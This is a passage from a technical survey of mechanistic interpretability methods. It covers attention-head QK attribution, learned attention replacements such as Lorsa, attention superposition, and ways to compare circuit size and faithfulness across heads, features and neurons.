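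Fully explaining a token's attention score doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because softmax makes the weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. If "Sally" has a score of 5 and "sad" has 3, "Sally" gets e², or about 7.4, times as much weight. A pair of features that lowered the score of "sad" from 5 to 3 would matter as much as a pair that raised the score of "Sally" from 3 to 5, but it wouldn't appear in the list of terms for "Sally". A large term can also be irrelevant if it is equally large at every key. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for all the other tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

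Many models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key transformations depending on each token's position. The attention score then depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream, so the features alone can't explain the score.

### Heads as carriers of edges

A researcher also has to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues therefore put heads back into the attribution graph as carriers of its edges, not as nodes. For each edge, they calculate the head loading, which is how much of the effect passed through each head.

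This is difficult with transcoder features because two of them can be many layers apart. At each attention layer in between, the signal can pass through any head or skip the layer. With 12 heads per layer and five attention layers, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes, not counting the different tokens the signal could visit. A cross-layer transcoder has the same problem.

Kamath and colleagues avoid it by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through at most one attention layer. It is the sum of a part that goes through attention, a part that goes through the MLP layer, and a part that stays in the residual stream. The loading of one head on an edge from source feature s to target feature t is

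a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) A_ts

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A_ts is the head's attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2, and two heads have the same OV match of 0.5 between the features. If one head has an attention weight of 0.8 and the other 0.1, their loadings are 2.4 and 0.3. The researcher would then run QK attribution on the head with the larger loading to find out why it attended so strongly.

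Without transcoders, an edge through an MLP layer may again hold only for the prompt being analyzed. Kamath and colleagues also tried two methods that keep the transcoders, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. Graphs built from residual-stream features are probably also more redundant, since a feature that persists through ten layers can have a node in each of them.

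A single edge may also depend on many attention heads. Kamath and colleagues often found only a small set of important heads, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that it took more than forty heads to account for 80 per cent of one edge in an ordinary GPT-2 model, compared with five after the model was retrained to have sparse attention.

### Why Haiku says "Sally"

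On the "Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found the same two steps as in the induction diagram, but the heads match on more than the word "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the heads that carry "Sally" to the output attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. At the first "Sally", other heads bring information from "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding a name" feature in the key. The title feature is also active on words like "Mr.", so these heads don't simply attend to the previous token regardless of what it is.

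To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. They changed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at the first "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits could still have copied "Sally" if the heads had attended there. After this change, Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is strong evidence that the features affect the answer by directing attention.

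The researchers had to change so many heads probably because other heads compensated, like the backup heads in the IOI circuit. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

A head can also match several things at once. When a text calls an aunt "Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" in the query matches "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle in the query separately matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak, so the score is a sum of independent matches. Kamath and colleagues say that even this picture is greatly simplified.

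### Answers, opposites and bananas

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry "B" to the output respond to a "correct answer" feature in the key. Part of the attention score comes from this feature combined with the query's constant offset, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when it calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to a wrong option. They report that the results support this mechanism.

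The explanation doesn't show how Haiku identifies the correct answer, because Haiku attends to B after marking 1945 as correct. Haiku seems to mark it by combining features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question. Error nodes hide the details of how information moves between the two sets of features.

Given the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, Haiku answers "grand". The original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but didn't show what reversed the meaning. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries these edges, and that their attention depends partly on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku instead predicted French words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

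The most surprising result came from asking Haiku a yes-or-no question, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. In the graph, features on "banana" activated a "plausible properties of things" feature when the colour in the question was yellow, and a "discordant statements" feature when it was red. The features on "banana" differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different results.

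However, different heads carried the edges. The heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, while discordance heads do so when they don't. Yellow and banana features together raise the attention score of the concordance heads and lower that of the discordance heads, and red and banana features do the opposite. A reader who looked only at the features in this graph would miss the comparison, because it happens inside the QK circuits.

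On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the input to these heads' queries. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than the reverse change through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement.

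The same heads also help check "18+5=23". A feature at "23" for numbers 5 apart matches the "5" in the correct sum and conflicts with the "6" in "18+6=23". Again, the researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first calculated the right answer. They have tested only a few kinds of statement, so it isn't clear how much these heads can check.

### Reading a head across many texts

These studies label heads by what they do on one prompt. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to run the same attributions on ordinary text and to break down each head's output into features it reads and features it writes.

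The rhyme-matching induction head is easy to explain in this way. At "gleam", the query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line. The best-matching key is the line break after "dream", which has a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then reads "current token is a line break" and writes "say line break", as in an ordinary induction head, so only the rule for where to attend is unusual. Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, items at the same position in two lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

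The answer selection head is harder to explain. Kamath and colleagues had studied it on multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues examined it in different contexts, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind, and the head copied the marked content.

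The features differ from one context to another. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Judging from a list of feature pairs, the head would therefore appear to have many separate behaviours. To check this, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and found that other features which ended up nearby mark relevant content in other contexts. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the head maps them to similar directions, so it treats them as nearly the same. For the line width head, by contrast, the features closest to one of its year features were all about years.

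Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head is monosemantic, with one role that applies to many kinds of content. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on new text. If they are right, the head may be a single high-rank unit, which uses many directions to do one job. Splitting it into pairs of features would make each piece easier to name but hide what the pieces have in common.

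Feature pairs are more helpful when the words don't explain the attention. The head that seemed to detect the odd one out in lists of cities also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed that the largest match was between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambia feature at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other 51 African countries instead, the median was 0.27. Whether the two countries differ clearly matters, but that doesn't explain why the attention is so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most other countries.

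### Learned replacements for attention layers

Another approach is to train a new set of units to replace the attention layer, as transcoders replace an MLP layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe multi-token transcoders, in which an encoder computes sparse features at each source token. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a mix of the real patterns of all the heads in the layer, with a fixed weight for each head. A decoder then writes the feature's direction at the tokens that attend to the source.

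He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead train thousands of new heads with their own attention patterns. They call the method Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. At token i, a Lorsa head computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_v · xⱼ)

and writes zᵢ w_o. The vector w_v is the only direction it reads, and w_o is the only direction it writes. At each token, Lorsa keeps the heads with the largest values of z and discards the rest.

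Attention-output SAEs, the simplest alternative, start from what the real heads have already written. The table compares the three.

| Method | What it makes sparse | Where the attention weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Features in the layer's output | The original heads |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features at the source token | Fixed mixtures of the original heads' patterns |
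| Lorsa | Heads active at each token | Newly learned QK circuits, shared by groups of heads |

Only Lorsa has a QK circuit of its own to explain. The other two methods inherit the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

Lorsa produces many nodes. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads, and 64 of them are active at each token. Over 12 layers and 20 tokens, that is 15,360 active heads before pruning, compared with 2,880 combinations of original head and token. However, the Lorsa heads have narrower functions, such as induction for surnames or for the word "you". He and colleagues compared automatic interpretability scores for Lorsa and attention-output SAEs in 24 layer-by-layer tests. Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and about the same in the other 15, so its units are roughly as easy to label as SAE features.

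In Llama-3.1-8B, a few such units can identify a number. For "36+62=", three Lorsa heads bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

### Why one behaviour becomes many units

Attention-output SAEs tend to learn a separate feature for each word that an induction head copies. The other two methods split copying too, because they also give each unit a single output direction. Each unit's OV circuit reads one direction and writes one direction, so it has rank 1, while copying has a much higher rank. Suppose an induction head can copy three words whose features point in perpendicular directions, and turns each into its own "say" feature. A rank-1 unit can write only one of these "say" directions,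 so replacing the head takes three units.

Jermyn and colleagues saw this in their multi-token transcoders. Many induction features had almost identical head weights, so they attended to the same tokens and differed only in what they moved. One could treat such features as one unit. But when the researchers grouped all the features this way, the group sizes followed a smooth curve, with no gap between narrow and broad behaviours, so it is unclear how many output directions a better unit should have.

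The QK side is harder to simplify. He and colleagues found that Lorsa performed much worse with small QK circuits, so they kept the circuits at full size and made each group of 64 heads in Pythia-160M share one. It is unclear whether a reader can understand one of these heads without the other 63. In early attempts, He and colleagues also failed to find Lorsa heads that feed another head's queries or keys, which is the connection the two-head induction diagram depends on.

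Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn sparse features for queries and keys directly. In their method, each query feature can match only one key feature, which would reduce 10,000 pairs to at most 100. But with one direction on each side, they struggled to reproduce the model's attention patterns accurately. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features, including one for surnames and one for syllables in words that start with C or K. They present this as preliminary work and suspect that attention may need units with more than one direction.

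Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, that combine transcoder features with learned attention units called Lorsa heads. A user can click on a Lorsa head to see which features and pairs of features contributed most to its attention. This adds the missing explanation of attention to the graph, but readers must also interpret a second kind of node with its own examples.

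### Do behaviours spread across several heads?

QK attribution examines one head at a time, which could be misleading if several heads carry out a behaviour together. Attention superposition is the idea that some behaviours are spread across heads so that no single head shows them clearly. Suppose one head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6 and "Mary" 0.4, while another gives "Sally" 0.1, "Mary" 0.4 and the first token of the text 0.5. If later layers subtract the second head's output from the first's, "Mary" cancels and "Sally" keeps a weight of 0.5. If the first token carries nothing relevant, the two heads together attend only to "Sally", although neither does so alone.

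Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition. When they trained a version of their multi-token transcoder in which each feature could use only one head, it usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and many of these attended to seemingly unrelated tokens. About 25 per cent of the Lorsa heads studied by He and colleagues corresponded to several original heads. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds preliminary evidence from a small transformer. The transformer's second-layer heads had the same attention patterns on average but often differed on individual sequences, and their combined effect wasn't the sum of their separate effects.

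In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Progress on Attention*, nevertheless wrote that they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any individual head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The earlier evidence doesn't meet this standard. For instance, the Lorsa head for the word "you" that He and colleagues found draws about equally on two heads in Pythia-160M, but each of those is recognisable as an induction head by itself, so the Lorsa head could span both just because they do the same job.

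A possible case appeared the next day in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). The researchers split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen to cause as much damage as possible. Some pieces in the attention layers span several heads and work together in ways the researchers could interpret. They say this may be the first satisfying breakdown of attention computations that involve multiple heads.

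This is stronger evidence than the transcoder comparison because the pieces come from the model's own weights and have to survive adversarial removal. A piece that spans several heads would count as superposition in Luger and colleagues' sense if those heads are hard to interpret separately. If a piece spans three heads with the same readable role, it would be another case of duplication. A four-layer model may not be a good guide to how often superposition or duplication happens in a model like Haiku.

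## Comparing the size and faithfulness of circuits with different nodes

The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, and the acronym graph has 55 nodes after pruning at the default threshold. A head is a much bigger object than a feature, so the circuit of heads isn't necessarily smaller, even though it has about half as many nodes.

Some arithmetic, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on what we count. Suppose you want to tell a colleague which nodes belong to a circuit. The number of bits you need is the logarithm of the number of possible choices:

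log₂ (ways to choose 26 of 144 heads) ≈ 95 bits

log₂ (ways to choose 55 of 10 million features) ≈ 1,040 bits

By this measure the circuit of heads is about eleven times smaller than the feature graph. If we count the parameters inside the nodes instead, the feature graph is 60 times smaller. A head in GPT-2 Small has four matrices of 768 × 64 numbers, for its queries, keys, values and output. That is 196,608 parameters per head, or about 5.1 million for the 26 heads. A per-layer transcoder feature for a model of the same width has one encoder vector and one decoder vector of 768 numbers each, so 55 features have about 84,000 parameters.

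A cross-layer feature is larger because it has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a 12-layer model, each feature has 6.5 decoder vectors on average, so 55 features have about 317,000 parameters in total, still far fewer than the heads.

Neither count includes the dictionary that the features come from. Ten million per-layer features of this width would take about 15 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 Small has. That is a lot of parameters for explaining one prompt, but the dictionary's size matters less if researchers reuse it for thousands of prompts.

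### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make this kind of accounting precise for SAEs. They imagine sending a friend a model's activations in the form of the feature activations for each token and the decoder that turns them back into the original activations. The description length is the total number of bits sent. The friend needs the decoder only once, so with enough text the feature activations make up nearly all of the message.

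If L₀ features are active at a token, out of a dictionary of D, the cost per token is at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits for one feature's activation and log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature it is. Making the dictionary larger usually lowers L₀ but raises log₂ D, so the sparsest SAE doesn't always give the shortest description.

For a published GPT-2 SAE with 65 of its 25,000 features active and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary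 SAE still has the shortest description, but the comparison somewhat favours it because it captures only 93 per cent of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

The same formula gives a rough comparison of the two circuits. A head's output is 64 numbers, so sending the outputs of 26 heads at one token each would take 26 × 64 × 7 = 11,648 bits. Sending 55 features from a dictionary of 10 million would take 55 × (7 + 23.3), or about 1,660 bits. So naming the heads takes few bits, but describing what they did on a particular prompt takes many more.

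A short message can still be hard to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require what they call independent additivity. This means that a reader should be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. The 64 numbers in a head's output generally don't meet this requirement, because no single number has a meaning of its own.

Description length also gives a reason to avoid some feature splitting. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present 10 per cent of the time. An SAE can learn one feature for each, or it can learn three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both". A sparsity penalty always favours the larger set, as with the coloured shapes. The description length depends on how often the concepts occur together:

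| Both present | Active features, two / three | Bits, two / three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| 8% of the time | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.69 |

The extra feature makes the description slightly longer when A and B are independent, but shorter when they nearly always occur together. In the second case, "both" is probably a concept worth having.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. This is encouraging, but digits are much simpler than language, and the measure covers only activations, so it leaves out a circuit's edges and the English labels a person would have to read.

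### Neurons as nodes

MLP neurons are a third choice of node. They are much smaller than heads and, unlike features, are already part of the model. Two teams tested them on subject-verb agreement and reached opposite conclusions. In 2024, Marks and colleagues found that 100 features outperformed about 1,500 neurons, which seemed to rule neurons out. Arora and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on both the faithfulness test and the complement test. SAE features did no better for the same number of nodes.

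The biggest reason for the difference is what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of each MLP layer's output, while Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, before the layer turns them into an output. Each neuron inside the layer can affect every coordinate of the output, which has 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, so one relevant neuron can look like thousands of slightly relevant coordinates. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

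Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons. Nothing comparable happens to the coordinates of the output.

This left a smaller gap between neurons and features, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). RelP makes the model linear around one input by holding parts of its nonlinear functions at their recorded values. Llama's neurons, for example, use the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.88 and uses it as the slope, so multiplying the slope by the input gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which equals the output. The true slope is 1.09, which would give 2.18 and overstate the contribution.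 RelP also needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten.

The researchers use this linear version only to rank the neurons. They test the resulting circuit in the original model, so the good scores don't depend on the approximation being right.

The model may matter too. Marks and colleagues used the tiny Pythia-70M, whereas Arora and colleagues used Llama, which has gated MLP layers that multiply two signals together. Arora and colleagues speculate that gating lets a model store more features while keeping its neurons sparse. Their results on two Gemma 2 models also support their conclusions.

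In GPT-2 Small, a neuron has as many parameters as a per-layer transcoder feature, because each has an input vector and an output vector of 768 numbers. By the same illustrative arithmetic, 200 neurons would hold about 307,000 parameters, and picking them out of the model's 36,864 neurons would take about 1,790 bits. A circuit of neurons also has no error nodes and needs no dictionary.

The count of 200 nodes leaves out part of the full diagram, because the test treats only MLP neurons as nodes. Attention still runs but isn't counted. The diagram also includes many edges. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and pruned the connections between them, they needed roughly 100,000 edges to keep over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

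It is also less clear that neurons are as readable as features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. So some neurons have interpretable roles. But the six groups leave 234 neurons out of the diagram, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

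The Anthropic researchers who built the CLTs compared their features with neurons, and the features scored clearly better on interpretability. However, the researchers set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, running the same tracing method on the unmodified neurons. The neuron results are good evidence that features don't automatically give smaller circuits, but they don't show that a reader would learn as much from neurons as from features.

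### Pruning inside the components

Heads and whole MLP layers can also contain many irrelevant components. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) looked inside them by pruning GPT-2 Small at several levels at once. As in subnetwork probing, they learned a mask for each node, here every attention layer, MLP layer, head and neuron, and trained about 55,000 masks together. If an MLP layer's mask ends up at zero, all of its neurons are pruned too.

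They tried this on three tasks: IOI, year completion, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. They scored IOI and the pronoun task by logit difference, and the year task by probability difference.

| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP layers kept (of 12) | MLP neurons kept (of 36,864) | Score, full model | Score, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 37 | 3 | 1,333 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Years | 28 | 5 | 4,570 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
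| IOI | 21 | 12 | 24,564 | 3.18 | 3.20 |

On the pronoun task, two of the three remaining MLP layers needed only 149 and 80 of their 3,072 neurons. A diagram with whole MLP layers as nodes would have included all 3,072 in each. For IOI, every MLP layer and two thirds of the neurons remained. Haider and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for IOI add up to 24,564 active neurons, although their summary lists 12,300, which is the number they removed. A circuit with 21 heads can therefore depend on tens of thousands of neurons. Wang and colleagues didn't have to count these because they left the MLP layers intact.

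The method doesn't recover any edges, so it identifies the heads in the circuit but not how they connect. The 21 heads are very different from the IOI circuit described by Wang and colleagues. Haider and colleagues kept 11 heads in the model's first layer, none in the next eight, and 10 in the last three. Their circuit therefore has no induction heads or S-Inhibition Heads, but it still favors the right name as strongly as the full model does.

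The corrupted prompts may explain this. In this method, a pruned head outputs what it would have output on a similar sentence with a different answer. If the repeated name is in the same position in both sentences, the pruned S-Inhibition Heads will still send the right position signal, which is most of the information the Name Movers depend on. The heads would then look unnecessary because the corruption didn't remove their contribution.

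### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that this sort of problem affects circuit research in general. They tested the IOI circuit and two other published circuits with several reasonable-looking versions of the faithfulness test and often got significantly different scores. They list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

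- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of an activation, such as zero, an average, or a value from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it

Of the seven earlier studies they reviewed, no two had made all six choices the same way.

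Testing a circuit by ablating nodes rather than edges can overstate its faithfulness. Suppose a circuit contains heads A, B and C, with arrows from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. If the experimenter ablates only the nodes outside the circuit, A's output still reaches C directly, so the circuit may score well because of a connection that isn't in the diagram. Ablating every edge missing from the diagram would cut this connection and test the diagram more fairly. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

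Mean ablation can also make a circuit look more faithful. If every text used to compute the average has two names before a verb, the average activations of the ablated nodes can still carry the information that the sentence is about two people, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. If the average covers all kinds of text, the same circuit has to compute more itself.

If an experimenter repairs a run on a corrupted sentence by copying in the circuit's normal activations, nodes outside the circuit can receive them as input and pass the signal on. Damaging everything outside the circuit in a normal run blocks these routes, so the two experiments test different claims.

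Miller and colleagues think the ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform, so there is no single right test, and the best circuit for one ablation may differ from the best for another. This partly answers the complaint from Yu and colleagues that circuits found by patching do badly under stricter ablation, since such circuits may still be good ones for the task that patching defines. It also means that we can't tell which kind of node is more faithful by comparing the 87 per cent for the IOI heads with the 0.21 for the 86-feature agreement circuit, because the models, tasks, ablations and formulas all differ.

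### Error nodes and replacement models

Feature circuits have all these problems when researchers test them by ablation, and two of their own. One is that the error node may hold an important part of the mechanism.

The average size of the error is a poor measure of this risk. In the malware request written in scrambled capitals, errors hid what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder learns mostly from ordinary text, so it was likely to do badly on scrambled text. This is a problem for using feature graphs to study attempts to get around a model's safety training, because such attempts are often unusual by design.

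Feature labels also leave out information, and this loss doesn't appear in the error nodes. The Anthropic team says its labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active. A graph may therefore have a high completeness score even though a reader could predict much less from its labels than the score suggests.

The other problem is mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the replacement model computes its answers in the same way as the original. Matching activations don't guarantee this. Suppose an MLP neuron is active only when a text is in French and contains a quotation. If all the French text in the transcoder's training data contains quotations, a feature that detects only French will reproduce the neuron perfectly on that data. The error will appear only when both models are given French text without a quotation.

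CLTs carry an extra risk here because their features can skip layers, as in the Copenhagen example. Researchers therefore have to check whether the original model reacts to changes as the graph predicts.

### Disturbing both models

For individual pairs of features, influence in the graph predicted the effects of ablation fairly well, with the Spearman correlation of 0.72.

The Anthropic researchers also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They perturbed it and the original model in the same way at a single token, holding attention patterns fixed in both, and measured how activations changed in later layers of each model. They either changed an earlier feature or added a feature's encoder vector or a random direction to the residual stream.

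One layer later, the changes in the two models were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even with the best possible scaling, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer probably comes from direction, not size.

The agreement between the replacement model and the original model gets much worse with depth. The directions diverge gradually, but the sizes become very inaccurate. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement model holds the normalisation steps fixed, while in the original these steps respond to the disturbance and can dampen it.

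Larger dictionaries didn't help. The largest reconstructed the model's activations more accurately but had slightly worse directions and bigger errors in magnitude. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, so the fact that CLTs skip layers can't be the whole explanation.

The successful interventions on supernodes, such as suppressing the "_6" features in 36 + 59, test only whether an answer moves in the expected direction when many features change at once, which may be why they seem to conflict with these results. An attribution graph makes far more detailed predictions about how much each feature will change every later one. The evidence supports using a graph to find a few important connections, which a researcher can then test, but not to predict the size of effects many layers later.

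Head circuits avoid this problem because they don't involve a second model. Their labels can still be wrong about the mechanism, but ablating a head removes part of the same model that the diagram describes.

### Shared benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on tasks they chose. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common test with four tasks and five models. One part of it tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter most for a task. Methods based on attribution and on learned masks did best. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP was the best attribution method on the benchmark.

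Another part tests how well methods locate a known variable in the model's activations. In the agreement task, the variable might be whether the subject is singular or plural. The experimenter changes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. SAE features did no better on this test than the ordinary coordinates of the activation. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples with known answers to learn which directions hold the variable.

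This result is disappointing for SAEs, especially since coordinates of this kind were such a poor baseline in the agreement experiments. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because distributed alignment search is trained to find a specified variable and an SAE is not. A researcher who already knows the variable has less need for features. The benchmark also doesn't measure the main advantage claimed for features, which is that a person can read them and notice something unexpected.

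*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, which scores circuits at many sizes. Researchers plot faithfulness against circuit size and take the area under the curve, so a method can't win on its score at a single favorable size. In the competition, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. This suggests that a ranking from a single method is fairly noisy.

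The area under the curve is a good way to compare two methods that use the same nodes. It doesn't solve the problem of comparing heads with features, because the horizontal axis is circuit size, and measuring size in nodes, parameters or bits could give different winners.

### Whether individual features are necessary

When a feature appears in a circuit, we want to know whether the model's output depends on it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested this on simple features that respond to a single word and its variants. The right label for such a feature is obvious, which makes SAEs easier to compare. They removed each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the logit of its word. They did this at every layer of seven model and SAE combinations, 208 layers in total.

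In 178 of the 208 layers, removing these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing other features of similar strength. Removing a feature in a late layer had a larger direct effect on the output, while removing one in an early layer caused more disruption in the layers after it.

Because a significant effect can still be small, Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word kept roughly its old rank among the predictions read from the same layer. They counted it as recovered if its rank number no more than doubled, with some leeway for words near the top. With the LlamaScope SAEs, words recovered 96 to 98 per cent of the time, so other features must have carried much the same information. With the GemmaScope SAEs, words recovered 62 to 71 per cent of the time in two of the three models and 91 per cent in the third.

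Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal importance depends on how the SAE was trained. That is plausible, but their largest contrast, between LlamaScope and GemmaScope SAEs in the full-depth tests, doesn't prove it. The LlamaScope SAEs were for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and the GemmaScope SAEs were for Gemma models, so the models could account for the difference. Better evidence comes from two Gemma models for which they had a second family of SAEs. When they matched features for the same words, the two families still differed, but by less.

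Like the backup heads in the IOI circuit, this redundancy can mislead a researcher who ablates one feature at a time. It also complicates comparisons between features and neurons. Arora and colleagues used LlamaScope SAEs in their main experiment, so their circuits may have needed more features than they would with a less redundant dictionary. Their additional tests with GemmaScope reduce this concern.

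### How large a subgraph must be

Circuit studies usually track one narrow behaviour, such as a model's preference for "Mary" over "John". In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model is needed to reproduce its whole prediction on ordinary text. They studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using sentences from Wikipedia.

Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token, and their edges are the updates that attention heads and MLP layers make to those states. Every head has a separate edge for each pair of tokens, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges on a text of 100 tokens. The method scores an edge by the size of its update relative to the others that enter the same node. It then works backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring available edge until it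 reaches a chosen total.

Kervadec and colleagues compare the subgraph with the full model using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the subgraph gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The distance is (0.3 + 0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.3. A test that compared only the top answers would miss this difference, because both give the first token the highest probability.

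About 0.1 per cent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. In the 100-token example, that is about 5,000 edges, which is still far too many for a person to read. With 1 per cent of the edges, or about 50,000 in the same example, the subgraph recovered between 40 and 60 per cent of the probability. Recovering much more than that took around ten times as many edges.

Kervadec and colleagues present these sizes as an upper bound. They are probably too high, because a large update isn't always an important one and a better method might find smaller subgraphs. Their method also replaces missing edges with zeros, which can push the model into states it never normally reaches. The pattern is more convincing than the exact percentages, since it appeared in all ten models.

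Subgraph size also varied with the text, tending to be larger when the model's prediction was uncertain and smaller when its top predicted word was common. A circuit study that uses confident, one-word answers is therefore likely to find a smaller circuit than one that uses typical sentences.

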